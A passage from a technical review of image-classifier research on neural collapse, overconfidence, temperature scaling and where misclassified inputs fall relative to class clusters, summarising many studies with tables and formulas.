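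If a new input lies on the wrong side of the boundary defined by $\hat{w}$ by an amount $m$, the logit gap in favour of the wrong class is about $m\log t$ after $t$ steps, and the loss on that input grows at the same rate. The model's confidence in the wrong answer is about $1/(1+t^{-m})$, which for $m = 0.5$ is 0.91 after 100 steps, 0.99 after 10,000 and 0.999 after a million. A single such example in a validation set makes the validation loss grow without limit. The error rate need not rise, because the predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights, which settles towards $\hat{w}$ and may still be improving.

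Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the validation loss more than doubled, while the network made over a quarter fewer mistakes. The researchers therefore advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training.

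The theorem extends to more than two classes, and to the last layer of a deep network whose features have stopped changing. It does not cover training all the layers together or training with weight decay. It also depends on the optimizer, since Adam converged to a different direction in the paper's tests. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, in a related setting with noisy labels and more parameters than examples, gradient descent gives a calibrated classifier if training stops at a suitable time.

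### Test loss and wrong answers late in training

Guo and colleagues found that a modern network's test loss can rise while its test error falls. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately, but the loss then climbed again while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that size was the cause.

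An average loss does not show which images are responsible for the rise, so Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked correctly classified and misclassified test images separately. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate tenfold after epochs 150 and 250. The average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted probabilities became more concentrated on one class in both groups, and the ECE rose.

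This is the most direct evidence for the second claim. The run was as long as the 2020 runs that produced neural collapse, and it used the same dataset and a similar network. Errors became confident at the stage of training where collapse usually occurs, but Mukhoti and colleagues did not measure the spread of the features, so their result does not show whether collapse contributed.

Their published figures also allow an estimate of how confident the networks were when they were wrong. If a network is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence on errors is at least its ECE divided by its error rate. The last column below gives this bound for networks they trained with cross-entropy.

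| Dataset and network | Test error | ECE | Average confidence on errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 3.86% | 3.23% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 49.8% | 15.3% | 31% |

The typical error on CIFAR-10 was confident, but on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the bound allows for many low-confidence errors.

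Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to growing weights, and tested a loss function that discourages the growth. Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the example becomes easy:

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\log p_y$$

Under focal loss with $\gamma=3$, an example whose correct class already has a probability of 0.9 produces a gradient on the last layer's weights only about 0.4% as large as under cross-entropy. The focal-loss networks' weights at first had a larger norm than the cross-entropy network's, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, just as the cross-entropy network was becoming miscalibrated. Compared with cross-entropy, focal loss with $\gamma=3$ lowered the ResNet-50's ECE from 4.35% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.5% to 5.1% on CIFAR-100. Test error changed by about half a percentage point or less, rising on CIFAR-10 and falling on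 CIFAR-100. These results support the explanation but don't prove it, because focal loss also changes which examples the network learns most from.

Stopping training earlier was a poorer remedy. Choosing the cross-entropy checkpoint with the best calibration on validation data improved test ECE but significantly increased test error.

### Why the training set looks well calibrated

*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) measured calibration on both the training and test data. In the main experiment, a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, learned to tell cars from trucks by going through 10,000 small synthetic images 100 times. Early on, the ECE was below 0.05 on both sets, even though the network still mislabelled more than 20% of the test images. After about 1,000 batches, the ECE on the training images went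 to zero, while on the test images it climbed until it was close to the test error. By the end, most test predictions were in the highest confidence bin.

They split the calibration error on test data into two parts:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}}-\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

The first part was close to zero in nearly all their networks. The second, the *calibration generalization gap*, stayed below the ordinary generalization gap (the difference between test error and training error) throughout training for six kinds of network, including ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers.

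Confidence may keep rising because training keeps adjusting the logit scale to suit the training data. While the network is about equally accurate on new data, the same scale suits both. Once the network fits the training set completely, the scale that suits that set makes its predictions nearly certain, which is too confident for new data on which it still makes mistakes.

The overconfidence largely disappeared when Carrell and colleagues supplied new images in every epoch instead of repeating the same ones. Their networks' ECE stayed at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of test errors. Researchers have observed neural collapse when networks keep training on data they have already fitted. Compression and overconfidence may therefore appear together because they share a cause, even if neither produces the other.

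*Class-wise and reduced calibration methods* (Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, 2022) proves that the ECE of a consistently overconfident classifier cannot exceed its error rate. Carrell and colleagues add that a network able to fit its training set reaches this limit if cross-entropy training continues forever, because every confidence goes to 100%. A very accurate network can therefore have a small ECE even though nearly all its errors are confident.

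Carrell and colleagues present their two regularities as observations and do not know their exact scope. They trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images). They also cite Minderer and colleagues (2021), who found that the image networks of that year were well calibrated. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) caution against blaming overfitting alone. In theoretical studies of logistic regression with very many inputs, calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

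### Correcting the scale with one number

Temperature scaling shrinks the logit scale by dividing all the logits by one number $T$. In the ten-class example, $T=3$ reduces the logit scale from 30 to 10, and confidence in the wrong answer drops from 0.999 to 0.89. Practitioners usually choose the $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on labelled held-out examples.

Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem has a single solution whenever the network gets at least one of those examples wrong. At the solution, the average loss equals the loss expected if the rescaled probabilities were true. If the network gets every example right, the best temperature is zero, which makes every prediction fully confident. A calibration set that is too small can therefore make overconfidence worse.

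Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single fitted number, works well on data from the same source. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a DenseNet on ImageNet from 6.3% to 2.0%. When they fitted a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the best temperatures for their cross-entropy networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were between 2.1 and 2.8, so the logits were two to three times too large. For focal loss with $\gamma=3$, the best temperatures were close to 1. Rescaling the logits removed much of the calibration error, which suggests that most of the average overconfidence came from their scale.

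Panchenko and colleagues connect this to neural collapse. In a simplex frame, only the overall size of the features and of the weights can vary. They argue that training keeps increasing the product of these two sizes after the frame has formed, which overfits the product to the training set. Temperature scaling amounts to shortening all the weight vectors by the same factor, which keeps the frame intact. Guo and colleagues allowed a separate factor for each class and found that the factors were nearly equal. This could be because unequal factors would make the vectors unequal in length and distort the frame.

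Their argument is weaker for errors because it assumes that a new input's features land close to the mean of its own class, which describes correct answers much better than wrong ones. Their experiments also compare recalibration methods rather than tracking the lengths during training. One method fits a separate temperature for each predicted class, in case some classes overfit more than others. It lowered the ECE of a document classifier by 27% on average compared with a single temperature. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average reduction was 13%, smaller than the variation between test splits.

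Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing scale directly in *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*. They fixed the weights of a last layer as a simplex frame and varied only its scaling factor. On CIFAR-10, a larger factor made the network more confident but hardly changed its accuracy.

### What happens to the ranking

With two classes, temperature scaling preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. The confidence is $1/(1+\exp(-\Delta/T))$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two logits, so the input with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature $T$.

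With three or more classes the order can change, because confidence also depends on how many rivals the top class has. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes:

| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two competing classes at a moderate distance, while the second has one very close and one distant. Raising the temperature gives the moderately distant classes more weight, so the first input's confidence drops below the second's.

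The measured effects of temperature scaling on ranking are small. Mukhoti and colleagues tried to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers using the spread of the class probabilities. Temperature scaling changed the AUROC of one cross-entropy network from 0.617 to 0.597 and that of another from 0.968 to 0.976. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that it has no effect on ranking if the score is the largest logit or the gap between the top two logits, because dividing by $T$ preserves the order of both scores.

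Other ways of improving calibration can worsen the ranking of inputs by confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, so all inputs in a bin become tied. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning lowered the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers. The paper's own calibration method had no significant effect on that AUROC.

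*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses this distinction to decide how long to train. It divides the loss into calibration error, which a later correction can remove, and *refinement error*, which remains after the best possible correction. The two are generally lowest at different times, and the epoch with the lowest validation loss minimises neither. The paper's method fits a temperature after every epoch, keeps the network with the lowest loss after scaling, and corrects its calibration at the end. By the same logic, if the test loss rises late in training but the loss after scaling does not, the network has become too confident without becoming worse at telling the classes apart.

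## Where misclassified inputs land among the class clusters

If the logit scale is large enough, an error will be confident almost wherever its features lie, so high confidence is weak evidence for the third claim, that the features of errors lie close to a class mean. Whether that claim holds depends on how the network makes errors. The network may place new inputs slightly away from the mean of their true class, and occasionally far enough away to cross a decision boundary. Or it may map an input directly into the cluster of a wrong class.

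In the toy network, the car mean is at (−3.5, 0) and the truck mean is at (3.5, 0). A pickup truck with features at (−0.3, 0.4) is a *boundary error*, and one at (−3.5, 0.02) is a *wrong-cluster error*. The network classifies both as cars. A monitor that measures distance from the car mean can flag the boundary error, but it cannot distinguish the wrong-cluster error from a correctly classified car.

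### Errors as small random displacements

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* contains the mathematics of boundary errors, although it uses it to prove something else, that the simplex frame is the best arrangement of class means. The model treats each feature vector as its class mean plus random noise $z$, which has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. An error happens when $z$ carries the features into the region $R$ where a wrong class has the larger logit. A standard result on rare events, from the theory of large deviations, gives the probability of this when the noise is small:

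$$-\sigma^2\log P(z\in R)\;\to\;\min_{z\in R}\tfrac12\|z\|^2 \quad\text{as } \sigma\to 0$$

Apart from less important factors, the probability of an error is therefore $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance from the class mean to the nearest point of $R$. Errors concentrate near that point as $\sigma$ shrinks. The probability of an error at a distance of at least $1.1d$ from the mean is about $\exp(-1.21\,d^2/2\sigma^2)$, so the share of such errors in the total approaches zero.

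In a simplex frame, the point in a wrong class's region nearest to the true class's mean is the midpoint between the two class means, which is on the decision boundary. If the means have length 1, the probability of an error is about $\exp\left(-\frac{K}{4(K-1)\sigma^2}\right)$. No other arrangement of $K$ means with length at most 1 makes this probability fall faster as the noise level $\sigma$ shrinks.

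Suppose ordinary noise in the toy network scatters new trucks around the truck mean with a normal distribution. A truck has to move 3.5 units along the first feature to cross the boundary and 7 to reach the car mean.

| Standard deviation of new trucks | Error rate | Average distance of errors past the boundary | Confidence at that distance | Errors more than halfway from the boundary to the car mean |
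|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 16% | 1.84 | 98% | 42% |
| 1.75 | 2.3% | 0.65 | 79% | 6% |
| 0.875 | 0.003% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.003% |

When features scatter less, the network makes fewer errors, and the remaining ones lie closer to the boundary. If collapse tightened the features of new inputs as it does those of training inputs, it would make errors easier rather than harder to detect.

But the scatter of training images is much too small to explain real error rates. Zhao and colleagues measured an NC1 of 0.05 for a network trained on the ten classes of FashionMNIST. If the features scatter equally in all the directions that separate the classes, an NC1 of 0.05 puts each boundary about 9.5 standard deviations from the class mean. Scatter that small would cause fewer than one error in a billion billion images. The FashionMNIST networks in the 2020 experiments mislabelled about 6% of test images.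 Under the same assumptions, test images would have to scatter about four times as widely as training images to produce that many errors. Even then, the average misclassified image would lie only about 13% of the way from the boundary to the wrong class mean.

This last figure depends on displacements being normally distributed, which makes large ones far rarer than moderate ones. Some photographs, such as a pickup seen from an angle absent from the training images, may produce very large displacements. If a few such inputs cause most of the errors, those errors may land far from the boundary. Whether the features of errors lie near a class mean therefore depends on how the network handles its most unusual inputs, which the normal model leaves out.

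### Weak and strong test collapse

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives wrong-cluster errors an exact form. Let $h_t(x)$ be the features of a new input $x$ after $t$ steps of training on a fixed training set. *Weak test collapse* means that there are $K$ distinct points such that, with probability 1,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_t(x)\in\{\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K\}$$

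*Strong test collapse* requires each input to go to the right point:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} h_t(x)=\mu_{y^*(x)}$$

Here $y^*(x)$ is the most probable class for that input. Both definitions must hold for training sets of every size.

Strong test collapse cannot be achieved in practice, because even a network trained on ten images would have to send every new image to its correct point, so that the best possible label could be read from the features. Under weak test collapse, a new truck may end up at the car point, and no detector that uses the features or logits could then tell it from the correctly labelled cars. Weak test collapse is therefore the limiting case in which every error is a wrong-cluster error.

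Hui and colleagues describe how to build a network whose features contain only its predicted label. Added layers replace the features with a code for the network's decision, for example (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "truck", without changing its predictions or accuracy. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, because the network would have to map a continuous range of images onto a handful of points.

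To test this, they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. Each network trained for 80,000 steps with 128 images per step, or about 205 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. All the networks reached zero training error and a training loss close to zero. To measure strong collapse, they computed the ratio $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$ on the test features. To measure weak collapse, they replaced the class means with $K$ centres, which a clustering algorithm found without using labels, and measured each input's distance from the nearest centre.

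The training features collapsed in many of the settings, although a noticeable spread remained in some networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10. The test features did not collapse to a negligible spread in any setting. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weak test measure was smaller than the strong one, but it also levelled off well above the training spread.

The test features of Yang and colleagues' five-label network also did not collapse to five points. A linear classifier recovered the original ten classes for over 93% of the test images, and no classifier could have done so for more than half if the features had fully collapsed. However, some information did seem to disappear in an experiment by Hui and colleagues. They trained networks on two broad labels, such as animals and objects, and then retrained them on the finer classes. The networks whose training features had collapsed further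 were less accurate after retraining.

Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a VGG-11 on subsets of FashionMNIST. With more training images, the test features became tighter and the training features looser. The researchers attribute the looser training features to stopping after a finite time, and expect the training spread to reach zero eventually for every training set size. When training stopped, the mismatch between training and test spread was largest for the smallest training sets, so a monitor tuned to the training spread would be most misleading for models trained on those sets.

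### Why the average spread does not locate the errors

Because weak test collapse fails, we know that not every new input lands on one of a few points. The misclassified inputs may still do so, because the measure averages over all test inputs, most of which the network classifies correctly. Suppose a ten-class network misclassifies 10% of its test images. If it mapped every correctly classified image exactly to its class mean and every misclassified image exactly to a wrong class mean, the weak measure would be zero and the strong one about 0.27. Spreading out only the correctly classified images would raise the weak measure, even with every misclassified image still at a wrong mean.

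Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about test data. They compare the variance of two classes with the distance between their means:

$$V=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_1+\mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2}$$

They prove that, with high probability,

$$V_{\text{new}}\le (V_{\text{train}}+B)(1+A)^2$$

The terms $A$ and $B$ depend on how well averages over the training examples match averages over new ones. With $m$ training examples per class, both typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, provided the class means stay well apart. If the training features collapse and each class has enough examples, the features of new inputs must therefore cluster tightly too.

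Hui and colleagues reply that this is not test collapse as they define it, because the spread vanishes only as the number of examples grows, not as training on a fixed set continues. The two results are compatible, and Hui and colleagues also found tighter test features with more training data in their experiments.

A small $V$ limits the number of errors more than their location. Suppose two classes have equal variance and $V$ is 0.01. An input at the wrong class mean is a full class distance from the mean of its own class, so at most 1% of inputs can be there. An input at the midpoint is half that distance away and adds a quarter as much to the variance, so up to 4% could be there. The same $V$ can therefore come from many errors near the boundary or fewer in the wrong cluster, and researchers have to examine the misclassified inputs separately to find out which occurred.

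### Adversarial images that jump between clusters

The clearest examples of inputs moving from one cluster to another come from adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that the network mislabels it. In the 2020 experiments on neural collapse, most combinations of network and dataset became harder to fool during the terminal phase, but the median gain was small. The smallest change that fooled a network grew by a median of 0.025, on a scale where 1 is the size of the image itself.

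Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, until the training features had collapsed. They then attacked the training images, altering each one in ten steps to increase the loss on its true label while changing each colour value by at most 8 in total on a scale from 0 to 255. The networks' accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

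Su and colleagues found no trace of the collapsed pattern when they grouped the altered images by true class. They then grouped the images by predicted class and compared each group's average features with the mean of the unaltered images of that class. The two pointed in nearly the same direction, whereas the means of different classes are about 96 degrees apart. They call this result "cluster leaping". The attack did not require this, since it only pushed each image away from its true label and could have left the features between several classes.

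Random noise of the same size had almost no effect on the collapsed pattern. The network therefore dampens most small changes to an image but greatly amplifies a few. The model of equal noise in all directions does not account for these few, and reducing the ordinary scatter does not protect against them.

A second attack steered every image towards a target class, the next one on the list after its own, and succeeded every time. The average directions of the altered images matched those of the target classes, but their average lengths differed from class to class, and the features within each group stayed spread out. NC1 did not fall as it had for the unaltered images. These measurements support a weaker claim than the one in Su and colleagues' introduction, which describes the altered images as landing almost exactly at the target class mean. A detector that uses only angles might miss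 these images on average, but one that uses distances or lengths could still use the differences in spread and length. The comparison uses group averages, so it doesn't show how close any single image came to the class mean.

An adversarial image can resemble another class in the final features and still partly resemble its true class in earlier layers. Su and colleagues computed the mean of each class in every layer and assigned each altered image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers, this method classified about 40% of the altered images correctly, four times the rate expected from guessing, while the full network classified none correctly. The altered images were also about as tightly clustered by true class as the unaltered ones in those layers, and a difference appeared only in later layers.

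Collapse does not protect a network against such attacks or prevent it from being made robust to them. Su and colleagues also used adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images throughout training. Its features collapsed for both altered and unaltered training images, and both sets formed the same simplex frame. TRADES, another method for making networks robust, also drove training loss to zero but left roughly ten times as much spread and no simplex frame. On test images, the adversarially trained networks were even further from collapse than the ordinary ones.

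An attacker searches for the rare change that moves an image into another cluster. Su and colleagues' results show that such changes exist for practically every training image, but not how often one occurs by accident in an ordinary photograph.

### Mislabelled training examples

Training can put an image in the wrong cluster if its label is wrong. A truck photograph labelled "car" counts as a training error until the network classifies it as a car, and collapse then pulls its features towards the car mean. *Memorization-Dilation* (Nguyen, Levie and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier result that training features collapse even when the labels are completely random.

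They studied the milder case of partly wrong labels. They took two classes from each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and randomly relabelled 2.5% to 40% of the training images. With two classes, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so at most about 20% of the labels were wrong. The network had nine hidden layers of 2,048 units but usually only two final features. For each relabelled image, they measured the distance between its features and the average features of unseen test images from its true class. They call the sum of these distances *memorization*, because it is large when the network has learned individual exceptions instead of what the class looks like.

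They then compared memorization with the spread of the test features, which they call *dilation*. As memorization increased, the square root of the test NC1 increased roughly linearly, at least while memorization was moderate. They explain that a truck mislabelled as a car still looks like other trucks, so to move it to the car cluster, the network has to separate similar images, which makes it less consistent on new images.

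Label smoothing, which sets the training target for the given label slightly below 100%, led to less memorization than ordinary cross-entropy and usually to better test accuracy. At equal memorization, the two losses gave about the same test spread.

Mislabelled images are thus a clear case of wrong-cluster errors, but only among the training data. For new images, the measured effect of mislabelling is that it widens the clusters, which produces more boundary errors. A new truck image that closely resembles a mislabelled one might also land in the car cluster, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. They measured how far relabelled training images were from their true class, but measured only the overall spread of test images.

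### Errors on corrupted images

Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, did separate right answers from wrong ones. They used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with added noise, snow, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. At the highest level, without adaptation, their vision transformer correctly classified 35% of the images with Gaussian noise and 22% of those with snow.

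For each image they compared the direction of the features $h$ with the direction of the weight vector $w_k$ of a class:

$$d_k=\left\|\frac{h}{\|h\|}-\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\right\|$$

This distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. During training, the distance between an example's features and the weight vector of its own class fell towards zero. Chen and colleagues call this *sample-wise alignment collapse*, or NC3+, because it extends NC3 from class means to single examples.

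On the corrupted images, the average distances came out in this order:

$$d_{\text{predicted}}^{\text{correct}} \;<\; d_{\text{predicted}}^{\text{wrong}} \;\ll\; d_{\text{true}}^{\text{wrong}}$$

Misclassified features pointed much more towards the predicted class than towards the true one, and this gap widened as the corruption became more severe. Chen and colleagues conclude that the features drift towards a wrong class. But the predicted class is closer almost by definition, because a network whose weight vectors have equal lengths always predicts the class whose weight vector is closest in direction to the features. Only the size of the gap is informative, and it suggests that many errors lie well beyond the boundary.

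The other inequality is more useful for detection. On average, wrong answers were less well aligned with the predicted class than correct answers were. These measurements are the most relevant to the third claim, and they fall between the two pictures. They are averages, so some errors may be as well aligned as a typical correct answer. They also ignore feature length and use weight vectors in place of class means, which is a good substitute only if NC3 holds.

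Errors that point towards a wrong class are a problem for networks that keep learning from their own predictions. Tent, a method that adapts a network to new images by making its predictions more certain, lowered accuracy on the snow images from 22% to 17%. Chen and colleagues' method pulls features towards several likely classes instead of only the predicted one, and also filters uncertain predictions. It raised accuracy on the same images to 69%. When they varied how many classes the method used, a single predicted class did worse than a well-chosen mixture.

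### Errors that change during training

A network's predictions at different times in training give indirect evidence about where its misclassified inputs lie. A small shift in a class boundary changes the prediction for an input close to it, but the prediction for an input deep inside a stable cluster should stay the same. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide which unlabelled inputs a tester should check first.

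Their method keeps 30 saved versions of the network, called checkpoints, from the last 90% of training. It chooses them to cover a range of values for how evenly the class weight vectors are spread, and always includes the final one. For each test input it computes how much the class probabilities $p^{(m)}$ of checkpoint $m$ differ from the final probabilities $p^{(T)}$, averaged over the set $S$ of checkpoints:

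$$\mathrm{TVD}(x)=\frac{1}{2|S|}\sum_{m\in S}\sum_{k}\bigl|p_k^{(m)}(x)-p_k^{(T)}(x)\bigr|$$

It then combines this value with the gap between the two largest final probabilities, so that inputs with changeable predictions or a narrow gap come first.

Liu and colleagues found that predictions had been clearly less stable, on average, for misclassified test inputs than for correctly classified ones, both with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and with a small network on MNIST. They interpret the unstable inputs as lying near the decision boundary.

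Their ranking results agree with that for most errors. They score a ranking by how early the errors appear, with 1 for a list that puts every error first. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a random order scored 0.53, sorting by the final network's confidence scored 0.942, and the new method scored 0.952. Most errors must therefore have had lower confidence than most correct answers, as boundary errors do. The gap between the two methods was larger for a transformer that classified film reviews, where sorting by confidence scored 0.725 and the new method scored 0.844. In that case, instability identified many errors that the final confidence did not.

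The contrast was similar for adversarial images. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, sorting by confidence scored 0.836, not far above the 0.748 for random order, while the new method scored 0.926. An attack designed for the final network may work less well on earlier checkpoints, which would make the prediction change between them.

But unstable predictions don't prove that an input lies near the boundary. The last 90% of a 300-epoch run includes a long period before the features have collapsed. A network could learn an unusual truck late and place it deep in the car cluster, and its predictions for that truck would change in the same way as those for a boundary error. The CIFAR-10 result also doesn't depend much on neural collapse, because the variation between checkpoints scored 0.952 without selecting checkpoints by their geometry or using the probability gap.

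### The distance that nobody measured

None of these studies measured how far ordinary misclassified test inputs lie from the mean of the predicted class. Chen and colleagues come closest, having measured angles to the weight vectors on corrupted images. In *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between each test input and the nearest class mean, but they compared familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones rather than correct predictions with incorrect ones.

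| Study | Inputs | Measurement | Wrong answers measured separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Ordinary test images | Spread around class means or cluster centres | No, average over all test inputs |
| Galanti and colleagues | New inputs from the training classes | Variance relative to the distance between classes | No, average over each class |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Relabelled training images and ordinary test images | Distance from the true class's test mean; test NC1 | Relabelled training images only |
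| Su and colleagues | Adversarial images | Angle between the average of each predicted class and its unaltered mean | Yes, but only as group averages |
| Chen and colleagues | Corrupted test images | Angle to the weight vectors of the predicted and true classes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Ordinary and adversarial test inputs | Change in class probabilities during training | Yes, but without feature distances |
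| Lin and colleagues | Familiar and unfamiliar test images | Angle to the nearest class mean | No |

A researcher could make the missing measurement simply by dividing each misclassified test image's distance from the predicted class mean by the typical distance of correctly classified test images from that mean. A ratio near 1 would indicate a wrong-cluster error, and a boundary error would have a much larger ratio if the correctly classified images are tightly clustered. The typical distance has to come from test images because training images can be several times closer to the mean. Repeating the measurement at several points in training would show whether errors move into the clusters as the training clusters shrink, or stay outside while the correctly classified test images cluster more tightly.

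## Whether compression makes errors harder to rank below correct answers

Researchers can test whether a score ranks errors below correct answers without knowing where the errors' features lie. If compression makes errors resemble correct answers, this ranking should get worse as the features become more compressed. But the most detailed study of compression and confidence measured calibration rather than ranking, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

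### What temperature scaling cannot repair

In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) studied the calibration error that remains on test images after temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a single number.

A two-class example shows how calibration error can remain after temperature scaling. Suppose half of a network's answers have a logit gap of 10 and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have a gap of 5 and are right 60% of the time. Correct confidences would require dividing the first gap by 3.4 and the second by 12.3. The single temperature that minimises cross-entropy is about 5, which gives confidences of 88% and 73% and an ECE of 10%. The answers with the larger gap are still more reliable, though, so an operator could reject the others first. A high ECE after scaling therefore doesn't prove that the ranking is poor.

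Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improves calibration. Wang and Zhang found that in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 this was true only before temperature scaling, and only up to a point. After scaling, the ECE rose steadily with weight decay and also worsened during training. Both patterns fit the suspicion about collapse, since weight decay and long training also pull the features of training examples together.

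To find out where in the network the damage occurs, they froze a trained network up to a chosen layer, trained a new linear classifier on that layer's features, and applied temperature scaling. They tested VGG-11, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a range of weight decay settings. Accuracy increased with depth. The ECE after scaling fell from the early layers to the later middle ones, then climbed steeply over the last few. Between layers 15 and 17 of ResNet-18, average accuracy rose by only 0.14 percentage points while calibration became much worse. Networks with different weight decay had nearly the same ECE in the middle layers and diverged only near the end.

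Wang and Zhang measured compression in two ways. One was the coding rate, the number of bits needed to record the features to within a fixed error $\epsilon$. For $m$ feature vectors of $d$ numbers each, arranged in a matrix $Z$, the basic formula is

$$L(Z,\epsilon)=\frac{m+d}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{d}{m\epsilon^2}ZZ^\top\right)$$

One measure of compression is the number of bits needed to encode the features, which is lower when they vary less or in fewer directions. The other is the reconstruction loss of a small decoder trained to rebuild the original image from the features. A high loss means the decoder recovered little of the image. By both measures, networks with stronger weight decay had more compressed final features, and they also had a higher ECE after scaling. At layers 11 and 13 of ResNet-18, all the networks had similar reconstruction losses and similar ECEs. At layers 15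 and 17, both rose, with the largest increases in the networks with the strongest weight decay.

Both measures differ from NC1. If every feature vector shrinks by the same factor, the coding rate in the formula falls, but NC1 stays the same because it is a ratio. Reconstruction loss also depends on parts of the image, such as the background, that may be unrelated to its class. The experiments therefore link calibration to a loss of information about the image, and only indirectly to neural collapse.

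### Freezing the top layers early

Wang and Zhang also tried to prevent the compression. Their method, *progressively layer-peeled training*, splits the network into groups of layers and the training run into the same number of phases. After each phase, it freezes the topmost group that is still learning. With 11 groups and 350 epochs, the top group trains for about 32 epochs and the bottom group for all 350. The rationale is that most of the excess compression happens in the top layers, late in training.

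The table gives their CIFAR-100 results for one of two networks. The loss is the cross-entropy on test images after temperature scaling.

| Training | Weight decay | Accuracy | ECE after scaling | Loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0001 | 73.8% | 2.61% | 0.99 |
| Standard | 0.0005 | 77.3% | 4.60% | 0.92 |
| Layer-peeled | 0.0005 | 75.5% | 0.93% | 0.86 |

Layer-peeled training gave by far the lowest ECE, even with the stronger weight decay, but was nearly two points less accurate than standard training at that setting. The order was the same for the other network, with ECEs of 2.73%, 4.04% and 1.09%. The advantage was smaller on easier data, and on SVHN the first network had a slightly lower ECE with standard training and weak weight decay (0.44%) than with layer-peeled training (0.55%).

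The top layers also became more useful. In a layer-peeled ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 2.36 points between layers 15 and 17, compared with 0.14 under standard training. Reconstruction loss no longer depended much on weight decay. Because calibration changed when the researchers changed the late training of the top layers, a causal link between that training and poor calibration is more plausible. The experiment doesn't isolate compression as the cause, because freezing layers also changes what the remaining layers learn.

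On CIFAR-100, stronger weight decay lowered the loss after scaling from 0.99 to 0.92 (last column of the table), even though the ECE nearly doubled. This loss reflects both the remaining calibration error and how well the network separates the classes, so the more compressed network gave better probabilities overall after scaling. On SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, stronger weight decay made this loss worse.

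### Studies in which compression improved calibration

Other researchers have compressed features on purpose and found that calibration improved. They use the *information bottleneck*, a training goal that rewards features $Z$ for carrying information about the label $Y$ and penalises them for carrying information about the input $X$:

$$I(Z;Y)-\beta\,I(X;Z)$$

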